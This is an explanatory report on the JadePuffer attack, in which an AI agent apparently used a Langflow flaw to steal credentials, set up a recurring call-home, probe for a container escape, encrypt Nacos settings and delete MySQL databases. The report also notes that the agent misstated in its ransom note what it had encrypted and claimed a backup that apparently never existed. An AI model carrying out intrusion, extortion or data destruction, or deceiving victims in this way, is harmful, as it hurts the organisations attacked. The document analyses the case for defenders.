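# JadePuffer: the July 2026 ransomware attack that Sysdig attributes to an AI agent

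## What did Sysdig report in July 2026?

JadePuffer is the name that Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave to an attacker that used an AI agent to break into one server, attack a second, destroy data there and leave a ransom note. Sysdig published its account on 1 July 2026 and followed it on 20 July with an account of another attack by the same party. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, the first of the two reports, called the case the first documented "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove from beginning to end. (Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig.)

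"From beginning to end" refers to the technical work. A person still chose the victim and supplied the machines used to carry out the attack, as Clark explained some days later in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. Much of the coverage left this out. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, described an attack "with no human directing it", and Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) used nearly the same words on 17 July. That description is accurate if "directing" means choosing each command, but not if it includes choosing the victim.

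Sysdig's Clark classes JadePuffer as an "agentic threat actor", which he defines as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent rather than from a human-driven toolkit. The name JadePuffer therefore covers both the agent and whoever runs it.

### The terms and the machines

Ransomware is an attack that makes data unusable and demands payment to restore it. The usual method is encryption: a program scrambles the data with a secret key, and only someone who holds the key can unscramble it. Insurance Journal compares the ordinary attacker to a burglar who changes the lock and keeps a spare key, and the spare is what the victim pays for. (In the first JadePuffer attack nobody seems to have kept one.)

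A language model, or LLM, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write prose and code. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, reads the result and uses it to plan the next step. A conventional attack script can also react to results, but only in ways its author wrote into it. The agent showed this difference on the first server, where it asked a storage service for a listing in one data format and got it in another. The next piece of code it sent could read the format it had received.

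Each such piece of code is a payload, meaning code that the attacker sends to a compromised machine to run there. Clark counted more than 600 distinct payloads in the first operation. They went in through a remote code execution flaw, which is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider run their own code on the machine that hosts it. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, is in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications and agents on language models. In versions before 1.3.0, Langflow's function for checking whether code is valid accepts code without a login from anyone who can reach the server, and an attacker can use it to run any code they like. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE ransomware targets AI* (2026) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.8 out of 10.

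JadePuffer entered through the first server, an internet-facing machine running Langflow. Clark thinks such servers attract attackers because they often hold the keys to paid AI services and cloud accounts, and because people tend to set them up in a hurry, without network controls. From that server, the agent also found MinIO, a storage service that organisations run on their own machines to hold backups, application data and trained models. It searched the stored files for passwords.

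The target was a separate production database server running MySQL and Nacos. MySQL is a database that keeps records, such as a company's customers and orders, in tables. Nacos, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stores the settings other programs need to run and helps those programs find one another on a network. Without these settings, a company's services may no longer start or connect, even if their own code is intact. The agent encrypted 1,342 of the Nacos settings and then deleted whole databases.

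A command-and-control server is a machine the attacker controls. Compromised machines contact it to collect instructions or to signal that the attacker can still reach them. JadePuffer's agent set the first server to contact a command-and-control server every 30 minutes.

### The human jobs in an ordinary attack

A ransomware attack normally requires several kinds of people. Developers write the encrypting program, and some of them rent it to other criminals (ransomware-as-a-service). Someone must choose a victim and find a way in, through an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. The next stage takes long, skilled work at a keyboard. The intruder works out what the machine is and what it connects to (reconnaissance), collects passwords and access keys (credential theft), uses them to reach more valuable machines (lateral movement) and arranges a way to return if the first way in is closed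 (persistence).

The intruder encrypts data only after that. Many groups copy the data out first so they can also threaten to publish it. Clark (2026), in Sysdig's second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes this double threat as standard among ransomware-as-a-service groups. Once the ransom note is in place, someone still has to persuade the victim to pay, collect the money and provide a working key. Crystal Morin, a cybersecurity strategist at Sysdig, said in an August interview for The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that a ransomware campaign normally needs business sense as well as technical skill.

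According to Clark's later statements, the agent carried out the middle of the attack, from reconnaissance on the first server to the ransom note on the database server. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* divides the work the same way, with a human who organised the attack and a model that managed the rest. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* overstates the agent's role by saying it took over all the work humans traditionally do, which the article lists as planning the attack, picking targets and writing or generating the scripts.

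Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists negotiating with the victim among the steps that JadePuffer automated, and credits Sysdig for the information. But neither of Clark's reports describes a negotiation. They describe ransom notes with a contact address, and don't show that a victim ever wrote to it. So it would be wrong to count negotiation among the jobs that the agent has taken over, since there is no published evidence that any took place.

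The remaining work is still the part that used to require the most technical training, which is why Sysdig singled out the case. Clark said on the podcast that his team was by then following more than 100 agentic threat actors. Most of them do little more than break in and steal credentials, but JadePuffer went on to a second machine and to extortion.

### Dates

Clark's first report gives the times of some of the agent's actions to the second, but not the date. The late June date for the attack comes from CyberScoop. Clark also mentions one kind of behaviour that recurred in sessions weeks apart, so Sysdig had probably been watching JadePuffer for some time before it published. The second report dates the first to 1 July in one paragraph and 3 July in another, while the first report's own page gives 1 July.

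| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the Langflow flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting | The Hacker News |
| Late June 2026 | JadePuffer enters through Langflow and destroys data on the database server | CyberScoop |
| 1 July 2026 | Sysdig publishes its first report | Clark |
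| About 6 July 2026 | Clark tells reporters that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack | CyberScoop |
| First half of July 2026 | JadePuffer returns to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program, ENCFORGE | Clark |
| 20 July 2026 | Sysdig publishes its second report | Clark |
| 26 August 2026 | Clark and Morin discuss both attacks with Microsoft's podcast host | The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast |

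The flaw was public and on an official list of urgent repairs for the nearly fourteen months between the dates in the first two rows.

Reporters received the clarification of about 6 July, but a later copy of Clark's first report, which links to the second, still has no note about the person who chose the victim. The conclusion of the second report comes closer, with a remark that a human can point an agent at an environment and leave the extortion to the model. By August Clark was blunter, telling the podcast that "there's always a human behind it".

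### Sysdig's interest, and its position as the only witness

Sysdig sells software, including Sysdig Secure, that monitors running cloud systems and raises an alarm when a program behaves suspiciously. It also offers Falco Feeds, a supply of ready-written detection rules for Falco, an open-source monitoring tool. Sysdig advertises Falco Feeds beside the text on the first report's web page. In the second report, it tells Sysdig Secure customers that it maintains rules for several of the techniques JadePuffer used. Sysdig recommends the general kind of monitoring it sells in both reports.

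Sysdig gains when readers believe that AI agents now run ransomware attacks. This is a reason to be careful with its framing, especially the words "first" and "end-to-end", which are judgements that also make good headlines. It is a weaker reason to doubt the underlying material, because Clark's reports include captured code, timings and digital fingerprints of files, which would be risky to invent. The reports also mostly recommend steps that bring Sysdig no revenue, such as updating Langflow, changing the default keys in Nacos and keeping database administrator accounts off the internet.

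The narrow evidence is a bigger problem than the commercial interest. Sysdig appears to have observed the whole attack from one place. On the podcast, Clark said that his team had been able to "seed" the attacked system with hidden text to test whether a language model was reading it. If Sysdig could place text there for an intruder to find, it probably controlled the server, which suggests that the first server was a honeypot, a decoy set up so that defenders can watch attacks. Clark does not call it one in either report.

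He did call the database server a "third-party" machine, though. Insurance Journal instead describes the agent breaking into one company's systems and moving through them to its central database. If the first server was Sysdig's decoy, the two machines had different owners, and the agent used one owner's server to attack the other's. Sysdig would then have followed the destruction of the database through the payloads it captured on the first server. Nobody has published the victim's logs or its account of what was lost.

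CyberScoop and ITPro both note that Sysdig did not name the victim, and the names of most of the deleted databases are blacked out in Clark's extracts. Clark told CyberScoop that his team had not seen operations against other victims. Sysdig also searched threat databases, victims' forums and abuse reports for the email address in the ransom note and found no trace of it. That is consistent with a new attacker who had hit very few targets, but it also leaves no other known victim whose case could be compared with this one.

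No account based on separate evidence has since confirmed the case. WatchGuard, another security company, acknowledges in its *Ransomware* entry on JadePuffer that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, relays doubts from an analyst at the security firm Expel about how automated and how skilled the attack was, but the analyst was commenting on Sysdig's findings. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, also lists the case in an incident database. Its *JADEPUFFER* entry repeats the phrase "without human intervention", but labels its own summary as AI-generated and disclaims any official view.

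Microsoft's podcast host interviewed Clark and Morin about their findings but offered no Microsoft observations of JadePuffer, although the company has a large threat intelligence operation and could plausibly have provided independent evidence. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), last updated on 18 October 2026, still described the case as "a single vendor report" and set out to separate what was unconfirmed. Nearly all the articles about JadePuffer are based on the work of Clark and his colleagues, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

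Outsiders can check some of Sysdig's claims. Any laboratory that obtains a copy of ENCFORGE could identify it from the fingerprints Sysdig published and then analyse it, and anyone can look up the history of the Bitcoin address in the first ransom note. A confirmed copy would show that the ransomware exists, but not that an agent delivered it or that the June victim lost what Sysdig believes it lost. To test the claim about the agent, another team would need the full record of the sessions, with all 600-odd payloads and the replies to them, but Clark's reports include only extracts.

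## How did the agent get in, and what did it do on the first server?

The agent got in through Langflow's code-checking function. People build applications in Langflow by joining blocks on a screen, and they can rewrite the Python code behind each block. The checking function was meant to test that code, but it also ran parts of it.

### A code checker that ran the code

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2025), Naveen Sunkavally of Horizon3, a company that tests other organisations' defences, describes finding the flaw within minutes of opening Langflow's source code. The checker kept only imports, which load existing libraries, and function definitions from the code it received, then executed both.

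When Python executes a function definition, it doesn't run the function's body until something calls it, but it immediately evaluates some other parts of the definition. These include the default values of the function's inputs and any "decorators", which are expressions written above a function to modify it. Both can contain arbitrary code, so an attacker who put code in either place could get Langflow to run it during the check.

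An attacker also needs to see the results of its code, and an agent can't plan its next step without them. Sunkavally showed that the submitted code could deliberately raise an error with its output in the message, which Langflow then sent back. Clark saw JadePuffer get results this way in the July attack. In the June attack, every payload went through the checking function, even those meant for the database server.

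The severity score of 9.8 reflects how little the attacker needs and how much damage the attack can do. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires no account and no mistake by a user. If it succeeds, it can expose, alter or disable everything on the system. Setting a password on Langflow did not prevent the attack. Sunkavally had looked specifically for a way into servers with the login turned on.

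Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and Langflow released the fix in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. Working attack code was public by 9 April, so JadePuffer's agent did not have to discover the flaw itself when it attacked in late June 2026.

The fix put the checking function behind a login but did not stop it from running code. That made the login the only barrier, and Langflow's default settings logged visitors in automatically. CraftedSignal, a feed of security notices, describes how anyone could use the automatic login on versions up to 1.10.0 to become an administrator and then run code through the same function. According to Field Effect, a security company, IBM disclosed that flaw on 2 July 2026, the day after Sysdig's first report, and fixed it in version 1.10.1. (IBM has owned Langflow since it acquired the company behind it.)

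The automatic login needed another repair in the autumn. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that earlier fixes had shortened the sessions it issued, but it still issued them to strangers. IBM's bulletin of 28 October covers this flaw and another that requires no account, both with severity scores of 9.8. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that they affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that only 1.13.0 is safe. Strangers can therefore still take over a server whose owner upgraded only to 1.3.0 to shut out JadePuffer.

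### How many servers are exposed

The most detailed count is from May 2025, more than a year before the attack. *May 7 Advisory*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, found 1,156 Langflow servers on the open internet. Of these, 360 were running a vulnerable version, 287 had the fix, and 509 did not show a version. More than half of the servers whose version Censys could read were therefore still vulnerable five weeks after the fix came out.

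By June 2026 Censys had counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers, according to Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027*. That figure includes every version, so it doesn't show how many servers were out of date. In August, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws that attackers use, reported in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that hundreds of Langflow servers were still vulnerable, but they did not say to which flaws. If their scan is reasonably complete, the servers still open to the attack JadePuffer used number in the hundreds at most.

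An unpatched Langflow server was likely to be attacked even if no one had an AI agent. The security company TrendAI ran decoy Langflow servers from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit the code-checking function. VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through three Langflow flaws, including the one used in this attack. The totals can't be compared directly because they cover different flaws and sets of decoys. VulnCheck put one decoy online on 12 May 2026, and eight days later an intruder was controlling it through a different Langflow flaw.

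### Why attackers want AI-building tools

An application built with Langflow might send questions to a paid language model, fetch documents from cloud storage and look up customers in a database. It needs a key or password for each, and Langflow must be able to read them all while it runs. An intruder who takes over one Langflow server may therefore gain access to several other services, even if those services are themselves secure.

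Langflow's design makes the hasty set-up that Clark mentioned more dangerous. Reiter and colleagues note that Langflow's makers intended people to put it on the internet, so that outsiders could try an application without installing anything. Sunkavally points out that any logged-in user can run Python on the server as a normal feature, with no sandbox (a sealed area that limits what code can touch). An intruder who got past the login could therefore use that feature to run code, whereas in most web applications they would still have to find a way to do so.

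Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited, the one JadePuffer used. By mid-August 2026, it knew of eleven more.

Other AI tools have the same weakness. Sekoia, a French security company, set up a decoy running Flowise, a similar tool, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to language models and holds the keys for them. The number of targets is also growing. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses running AI services in early 2026, up from 183,000 the previous October.

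### From the survey to the internal network

Once its code was running, JadePuffer's agent surveyed the machine, as intruders usually do first. According to Clark, it checked which user account it was running under, the server's operating system and name, which networks the server was connected to and which programs were running.

The agent then searched for secrets, beginning with the server's environment, a set of named values a program receives when it starts. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the code, but any code running inside the program can usually read them, including code an intruder has sent. On a Langflow server with the login turned on, Sunkavally found the administrator's username and password in the environment.

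The search covered several kinds of secret at once:

- keys to language model services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini
- credentials for cloud providers, with the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei named explicitly alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- cryptocurrency wallets and seed phrases, the lists of words from which an owner can restore a wallet
- database passwords and configuration files

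The Chinese names fit the later target, which ran Alibaba's Nacos. They are weak evidence of where the operator comes from, because someone attacking Chinese companies from abroad would search for the same names, and a language model told to look for cloud credentials might include them without being asked to.

A stolen language model key lets an attacker run an agent at someone else's expense, while a cloud credential can give control of storage, databases and whole machines. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of what JadePuffer did with cloud credentials in a separate intrusion in early June. The attacker had taken over two service principals, which are accounts that belong to programs rather than people, in one organisation's Azure cloud. It used one to look around for nearly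 16 hours and the other to try to delete more than 100 storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of those attempts succeeded.

Microsoft's account is independent evidence that JadePuffer exists and destroys data, though it doesn't confirm what Sysdig saw on the Langflow server. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes other attackers whose agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for application credentials, then used the credentials inside the organisations that owned them.

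On the first server, the agent then copied Langflow's own database, which held stored credentials, keys and user records. It wrote the copy to files on the server, read them and then deleted them. Deleting the files left less for the owner to find, but it did not hide the theft from Sysdig, which was capturing the payloads.

Next, the agent scanned the internal network, which includes addresses that the Langflow server could reach but an outsider might not. It looked for databases, file stores, systems that hold passwords, and services that track where other programs run, and it tried their default passwords. Owners often leave these passwords unchanged on internal systems because they assume attackers can't connect to them.

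### The MinIO episode

This search led the agent to MinIO, a storage service that Clark says attackers are rarely seen using. The agent tried two addresses where MinIO commonly runs and got a response. It first ran a health check that needs no login, then requested administrative information, and then logged in with the default username and password to list what was stored.

That listing is the clearest example of the agent loop on the first server. The agent requested the list in JSON, a format that most modern web services use, in which each value follows its label inside curly brackets. MinIO returned the list in XML, which encloses each value between a pair of tags. Code written to read JSON can't read XML. In its next payload, the agent requested the list again and included code to read XML in MinIO's particular layout. This time it got the names and creation dates of the storage areas,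 which MinIO calls buckets.

MinIO follows the conventions of Amazon's S3 storage service, which returns listings in XML, so someone who knew MinIO well would probably have expected XML from the start. The agent seems to have made a reasonable general guess and corrected it after seeing the reply.

Clark gives the order of these events but not their times, so this episode alone doesn't rule out that a person read the reply and wrote the next piece of code by hand. Sysdig's timed evidence comes from the database server.

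The buckets held application data, backups, machine learning files and records from Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from written descriptions. The agent prioritized the Terraform records, which can include passwords in readable form, and a bucket of internal configuration.

The agent fetched two files from the configuration bucket, both with names that suggested they held credentials. One contained an access key and its matching secret. The agent's code saved these to disk and displayed them, so the agent could read them when planning its next step.

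Picking files by name is efficient, but it makes an intruder easy to bait. If the first server was a decoy, the key was probably worthless. Clark does not report that the agent got any further with the key, and the source of the password it later used on the database server is unknown.

### The call home

Before the attack moved to the database server, the agent added a job to cron, the standard Linux program for scheduling jobs. Every half hour, the job opened an address on the command-and-control server, giving up after five seconds if nothing answered.

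Clark classes this as persistence, but it was a limited form. The job contacted the command-and-control server up to 48 times a day, which showed the attacker that the machine was still running and could still make outside connections. As Clark published it, the job does nothing with the server's replies, so it could not fetch new instructions or reopen a way in. An intruder on one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys left much more behind, including a remote-control program and an hourly job that ran a script stored on the decoy server.

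JadePuffer had little need for anything stronger as long as nobody updated Langflow, and in July it simply used the same flaw again.

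## How did it destroy the database, and could paying have restored the data?

The agent logged in to the database server as root, MySQL's administrator account, which can read, change or delete everything MySQL holds. The server accepted MySQL connections from the open internet, and the agent already had the password. Clark never saw the agent find it. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, he later explained that someone had obtained the password in an earlier break-in and supplied it.

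The agent's code still ran on the first server and connected to MySQL from there, so the encryption key was created on that server, not on the victim's.

Root access to MySQL was enough for all the damage that followed, but the agent set out to take over Nacos as well.

### Three routes into Nacos

Nacos has user accounts and a login separate from MySQL's. According to Clark, the agent tried to get past them in three ways at roughly the same time.

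One was CVE-2021-29441, a login bypass. Nacos servers in a group exchange data, and versions before 1.4.1 skipped the login check for any request labelled as coming from another Nacos server. An outsider could attach the same label. Clark doesn't report whether the bypass worked. One of the databases the agent later marked for deletion was named "nacos-2.3.2", which looks like a version number. If the victim was running that version, the flaw had already been fixed.

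Another route was to forge a login token. When a user logs in, Nacos issues a short text stating who the user is and signs it with a secret key, so that it can recognise the text later. Nacos used to come with a default signing key, which has been public since 2020, and anyone who knows a server's key can sign a token that names them as an administrator. This server's owner had changed the key. The agent got the reply "custom secret in use" and gave up on forging tokens. (Clark's closing remarks still count an unchanged default signing key among the weaknesses behind the attack, which doesn't fit the reply he quotes.)

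Nacos keeps its list of users in a MySQL database. The agent succeeded by writing a new administrator directly into that list as root, which required no flaw in Nacos. The first account it created couldn't log in, and the agent corrected this 31 seconds after the failed login.

The new account seems to have made little difference, because the code that encrypted the settings connects to MySQL as root and never uses the Nacos login.

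### Eight minutes looking for a way out

Companies often run MySQL in a container, a closed-off environment that shares its host machine's operating system but should have access only to its own files and programs. An intruder who escapes the container can reach the host and whatever else runs there.

The agent spent about eight minutes checking for an escape. A MySQL account with enough privileges can read and write some files on the disk, so the agent wrote a small test file and read it back. It then tried to read the control channel of Docker, a widely used container program, and the files in which Linux records how it confines a process. In later payloads, it checked which folders it could read and whether MySQL had any add-on functions installed. Administrators can load such functions from compiled libraries, and a malicious function can run any command on the machine.

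Clark reports a cleanup but no escape. The cleanup was poor, since the published code deletes a test table that none of the published steps had created and appears to leave the test file in place. It also writes a second file to mark the cleanup as finished. An investigator with access to the server's disk could look for both files.

### Encrypting the settings

The agent then encrypted the 1,342 settings in Nacos. Its code generated a random key, printed it, and had MySQL create a new table with an encrypted copy of each setting next to its identifying names. The code also deleted the table of original settings and a second table of their earlier versions, which an administrator could have used to undo the change.

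WatchGuard points out that the agent also put the ransom note in a table, whereas ransomware normally leaves a text file. The note consisted of a message, a Bitcoin address and an email address. The version of the message that Clark published doesn't include a price. Two minutes after first inserting the note, the agent inserted it again with the exact number of encrypted settings.

The agent wrote in its message that it had encrypted customer data and personal information along with the settings, but the published code encrypts only the settings. Its claim to have used AES-256, the version of the standard AES cipher with the longest key, is probably also wrong.

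A Nacos setting might be a database address, the password for a payment provider, a time limit or a switch for a new feature. Programs that are already running can usually continue with the settings in their memory, and Nacos's client software also keeps local copies of the settings it last fetched. Problems start when a program restarts on a new machine, when the company needs more copies of a program to handle more customers, or when someone has to change a setting. A program that starts without a local copy may not even have the address of its own database.

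The company's engineers would then have to rebuild 1,342 entries from backups, local copies or memory. They would also have to replace every password in those entries, because the agent could have read the passwords before encrypting them.

### Which cipher, and how strong a key?

The agent encrypted the data with a function built into MySQL. By default, the function uses AES with a 128-bit key in a mode called ECB, according to Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5*. An administrator can choose a longer key, so AES-256 is possible. Every mode except ECB requires an extra random input, and MySQL returns an error without it. The agent's code did not supply this input, so if the code ran as published, it used ECB, with a 128-bit key unless someone had changed the server's configuration.

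The default dates from 2002, when MySQL introduced the function, and MySQL kept it when adding longer keys in version 5.6.17 so that existing programs would still work, as a developer explains in MySQL's *Understand and satisfy your AES encryption needs with 5.6.17*.

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a known weakness of ECB mode is that identical blocks encrypted with the same key produce identical output. The agent used one key for all 1,342 settings, and configuration files are repetitive, so the encrypted table would show which settings share some text. An owner with an old copy of one setting could use it to fill in matching blocks in others. But this recovers only text the owner already has, and it doesn't reveal the key.

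The key cannot realistically be guessed, although it was weaker than it looked. The code made it from two random 128-bit identifiers, but six bits in each are fixed, so the key had 244 random bits rather than 256. The code then wrote the result as 44 text characters and passed those to MySQL.

A 128-bit key holds only 16 bytes, or 16 characters at one byte each. Oracle's manual mentions a warning for keys that are too long but doesn't explain how MySQL shortens them. According to MySQL's source code documentation, MySQL cuts the key into 16-byte pieces and combines them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Here it would combine the first 16 characters with the next 16, then combine the remaining 12 with the start of the result.

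Every ordinary text character has a top bit of 0, so every byte in the shortened key does too. That leaves 7 usable bits in each of the 16 bytes, or at most 2^112 possible keys instead of 2^128. Some of these keys are more likely than others, which makes guessing slightly easier. But each byte still depends on at least one random character with 64 equally likely values, so the key is at least as hard to guess as 16 × 6 = 96 random bits.

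A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 2.5 billion years to try 2^96 keys, and about 165 trillion years to try 2^112. These numbers support Clark's conclusion that the wrong label on the cipher made no practical difference.

### Could anyone still have the key?

Working ransomware also generates random keys, but it gives the attacker a way to recover them. A common method is to encrypt each victim's key with a public key and leave the encrypted key beside the data. Only the matching private key, which the attacker keeps, can decrypt it. The agent's code contains no such step. Clark writes that the code printed its key once and never stored or sent it, and he concludes that the victim couldn't recover the settings even by paying.

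Truesec's *AI Used in Ransomware Attack* repeats that conclusion and calls the error critical for any serious ransomware operator. WatchGuard wrongly attributes the loss to the encryption algorithm. Anyone with the key can reverse AES, so the problem is how the code handled the key.

People make this kind of mistake too. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes a criminal group's program for attacking ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one server. A coding error made the program encrypt files with the wrong public key, so even the group could not decrypt them.

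Clark's conclusion is too strong where it concerns the key. Judging by the published code, the key could have survived in several places, though nobody has reported finding it or looking for it.

The most likely place for a surviving copy of the key is the agent's own session. The agent's code returned its results by printing them. The agent couldn't have corrected a failed login without reading this output, and the exact count in the second ransom note probably came from it too. If the encryption code's output reached the agent the same way, the language model received the key as text. A copy would remain in the session log if the operator's software kept one, and perhaps for a time with the company that ran the model. The claim that the key was "never sent" would then be true only in the sense that the code had no separate step for sending it.

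Sysdig may have the key too. Clark quotes several replies that the agent received, so his team recorded at least some of what came back. The key left the first server a second time in the MySQL command that encrypted the settings. Oracle warns that such keys cross the network as readable text unless the connection is encrypted, and the published code doesn't specify an encrypted connection. A full recording of the traffic leaving the first server would therefore probably contain the key. Clark doesn't discuss this.

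The victim's own logs are a third place where the encryption key might be found. Van Eeden (2014) reported to MySQL's developers, in *Bug #72158 Prevent logging of encryption functions*, that MySQL is designed to keep passwords out of its logs, but not encryption keys. The developers confirmed this the next day, and Oracle still warns in its current manual that keys appear in any log that records the command containing them. However, MySQL's log of all commands is off unless an administrator turns it on. MySQL also keeps summaries of the commands it has run, but it replaces the values in them, including any keys, with question marks.

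MySQL's binary log, a record of changes that other servers can replay, is less likely to contain the key. Oracle considers commands that use this encryption function unsafe to replay from their text, so MySQL normally records the resulting rows, which here hold only encrypted settings. But if the log went back far enough, it would also contain the original settings as people had entered them, and the owner could use those to rebuild the table without the key.

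So the settings may have been recoverable, but a victim who paid would have had to rely on the operator to search an old session log for one line of output. The agent had set up nothing to make that easy, and nothing in the published ransom message suggests that the operator knew it would be necessary.

### Deleting the databases

After encrypting the settings, the agent deleted data that it had not encrypted. It deleted individual rows first, then whole databases. The database names that Clark leaves partly visible suggest that they held data on customers, user accounts, invitations, loyalty points and website content. In its code comments, the agent called them "high-ROI" (return on investment) targets and justified deleting another database because it was the largest.

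At least one deletion failed at first. MySQL blocked it because a table elsewhere depended on the database through a foreign key, a rule that ties rows in one table to rows in another. The agent's next payload switched off the foreign key check for the whole server, repeated the deletion and switched the check back on. Clark presents this as an accurate repair. But in MySQL, a server-wide change to this setting affects only connections opened afterwards, and the published lines use a single connection throughout. Those lines alone therefore don't show that the second attempt succeeded, and without the victim's account, outsiders can't say exactly which databases were lost.

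A decryption key could have restored the Nacos settings if the table of encrypted copies still existed. It could not have restored the customer records, because the attacker deleted them and no encrypted version remained. Paying could have recovered those records only if the attacker had a copy.

The code encrypted settings in a database called "nacos", so "nacos-2.3.2" could have held a second set, perhaps from an upgrade. If so, the agent deleted data that might have helped restore the first set.

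When MySQL deletes a table, it removes the file, but the contents can stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. The published code doesn't overwrite anything. An owner who shut the server down quickly and had a specialist examine the disk might have recovered some of the data, though the chance shrinks the longer a busy server keeps running.

### The backup that nobody has found

The agent claimed in a comment in its deletion code that the data was "already backed up" to a particular internet address. Clark found the address nowhere else in the captured material and saw no evidence that anyone had sent data there. He treats the comment as an unverified statement by the agent.

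Clark was less careful a few days later, in an interview that CyberScoop published. He said that a person had set up, among other things, "the staging server used for the stolen data". That wording presupposes that the data was stolen, which his report had left unproven. Neither article mentions new evidence, so the report's more cautious version is more reliable.

Someone could still have copied the data without Sysdig seeing it. Sysdig saw what passed through the first server, but MySQL on the database server was open to the internet, so anyone with the root password could have connected from another machine. Clark later said that someone had obtained that password in an earlier break-in, in which case they could have copied the data before the agent began. But nothing published shows that they did. A language model can easily write a comment about a backup that never happened, and this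 agent had already misstated in its ransom note what it had encrypted.

Attackers have been making empty promises of this kind for years. In a common form of database extortion, they log in to poorly protected servers, delete the contents and offer to sell back a copy. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes 131 attacks by two groups on decoy MySQL servers set up in five places. One group copied nothing before deleting everything and the other copied only the first ten rows of each table, so neither could have returned the full data to a victim who paid.

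Victims still pay. In ransom notes from 60,427 compromised servers, van Liebergen and colleagues found Bitcoin addresses that had received about $498,000 in total, with about 94% of the payments for $1,000 or less. They advise anyone desperate enough to consider paying to first demand proof from the attacker that the data still exists. A group that keeps ten rows of each table could pass this test if it chose which records to show, so the victim should choose them. JadePuffer's victim would have needed to ask for a few customer records of its own choosing and one decrypted Nacos setting.

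## How did Sysdig conclude that an AI agent was at work?

Sysdig inferred that an AI agent was at work from the code, its timing and how it responded to what it found. The researchers captured the code that reached the first server and some of the replies, but they never saw the agent itself. Clark acknowledges that they had no view of its configuration or the instructions its operator gave it.

The claim that an AI agent was at work combines three claims: a language model wrote the code, a model chose each next step, and no person intervened during the attack. There are two other explanations to rule out. The attacker might have run a fixed script, one finished before the attack began. A model could have written that script but would have decided nothing during the attack. Or a person might have used an AI coding assistant during the attack, showing it each result and running the code it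 suggested. In that case, a model wrote the code and perhaps proposed the steps, but a person decided whether to take them.

Clark had dealt with the same problem in May in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026), his report on an earlier intrusion. He wrote that the attack was certainly automated, and that the question was whether someone had written the script beforehand or a model was composing it live. He conceded there, but not in the JadePuffer report, that speed and parallel work are common in sophisticated scripts and that a well-engineered human script could show any one of the signs he relied on.

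That report lists four lines of evidence. One is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, but Clark offers two explanations for the address, and only one is that a model made it up. His second report restates the case without mentioning the address.

### Code that explains itself

The payloads are full of comments (notes in code that the computer ignores) that explain what each step is for and why a database is worth deleting. Clark argues that people don't annotate disposable code this way, but language models do by default.

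The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show when it was written or who was directing the attack. A model would leave the same comments in a script it wrote a week earlier, or in code it wrote for a person carrying out the attack.

Some of the text depends on facts about the victim. The deletion code names one database and includes a comment that it is the largest. A ready-made script could have picked the largest database automatically, but its author couldn't have included the name without seeing the list. That suggests a model wrote this code during the attack, but it isn't conclusive, because anyone who already had the root password could have listed the databases earlier. A Chinese comment from the May intrusion is more revealing. It translates as "See what else we can do", which would be odd in a finished script.

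Some comments in Clark's extracts may not have come from the attacker. The line that prints the encryption key has a note beside it that the key was never stored or sent. This note reads like an analyst's remark, and Clark doesn't say whether he added any comments. However, he explicitly attributes the remarks about valuable databases to the agent.

Nobody has publicly identified the model. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models, but adds only that the agent accessed keys for four companies' AI services. Those keys were targets of theft, so they don't show which models the agent ran on. Clark doesn't name a model in either of his reports or say how many there were.

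### Fifty-four seconds on the Nacos login

Sysdig's best-known evidence is the failed Nacos login and its repair. Clark published the time of each step:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | Seconds since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Added a new administrator to Nacos's list of users | |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in as that administrator and failed | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | Tried Nacos's default username and password, and prepared a simpler password for the new account | 12 |
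| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again in a different way | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in | 11 |

The often-quoted 31 seconds run from the failed login to the payload that recreated the account.

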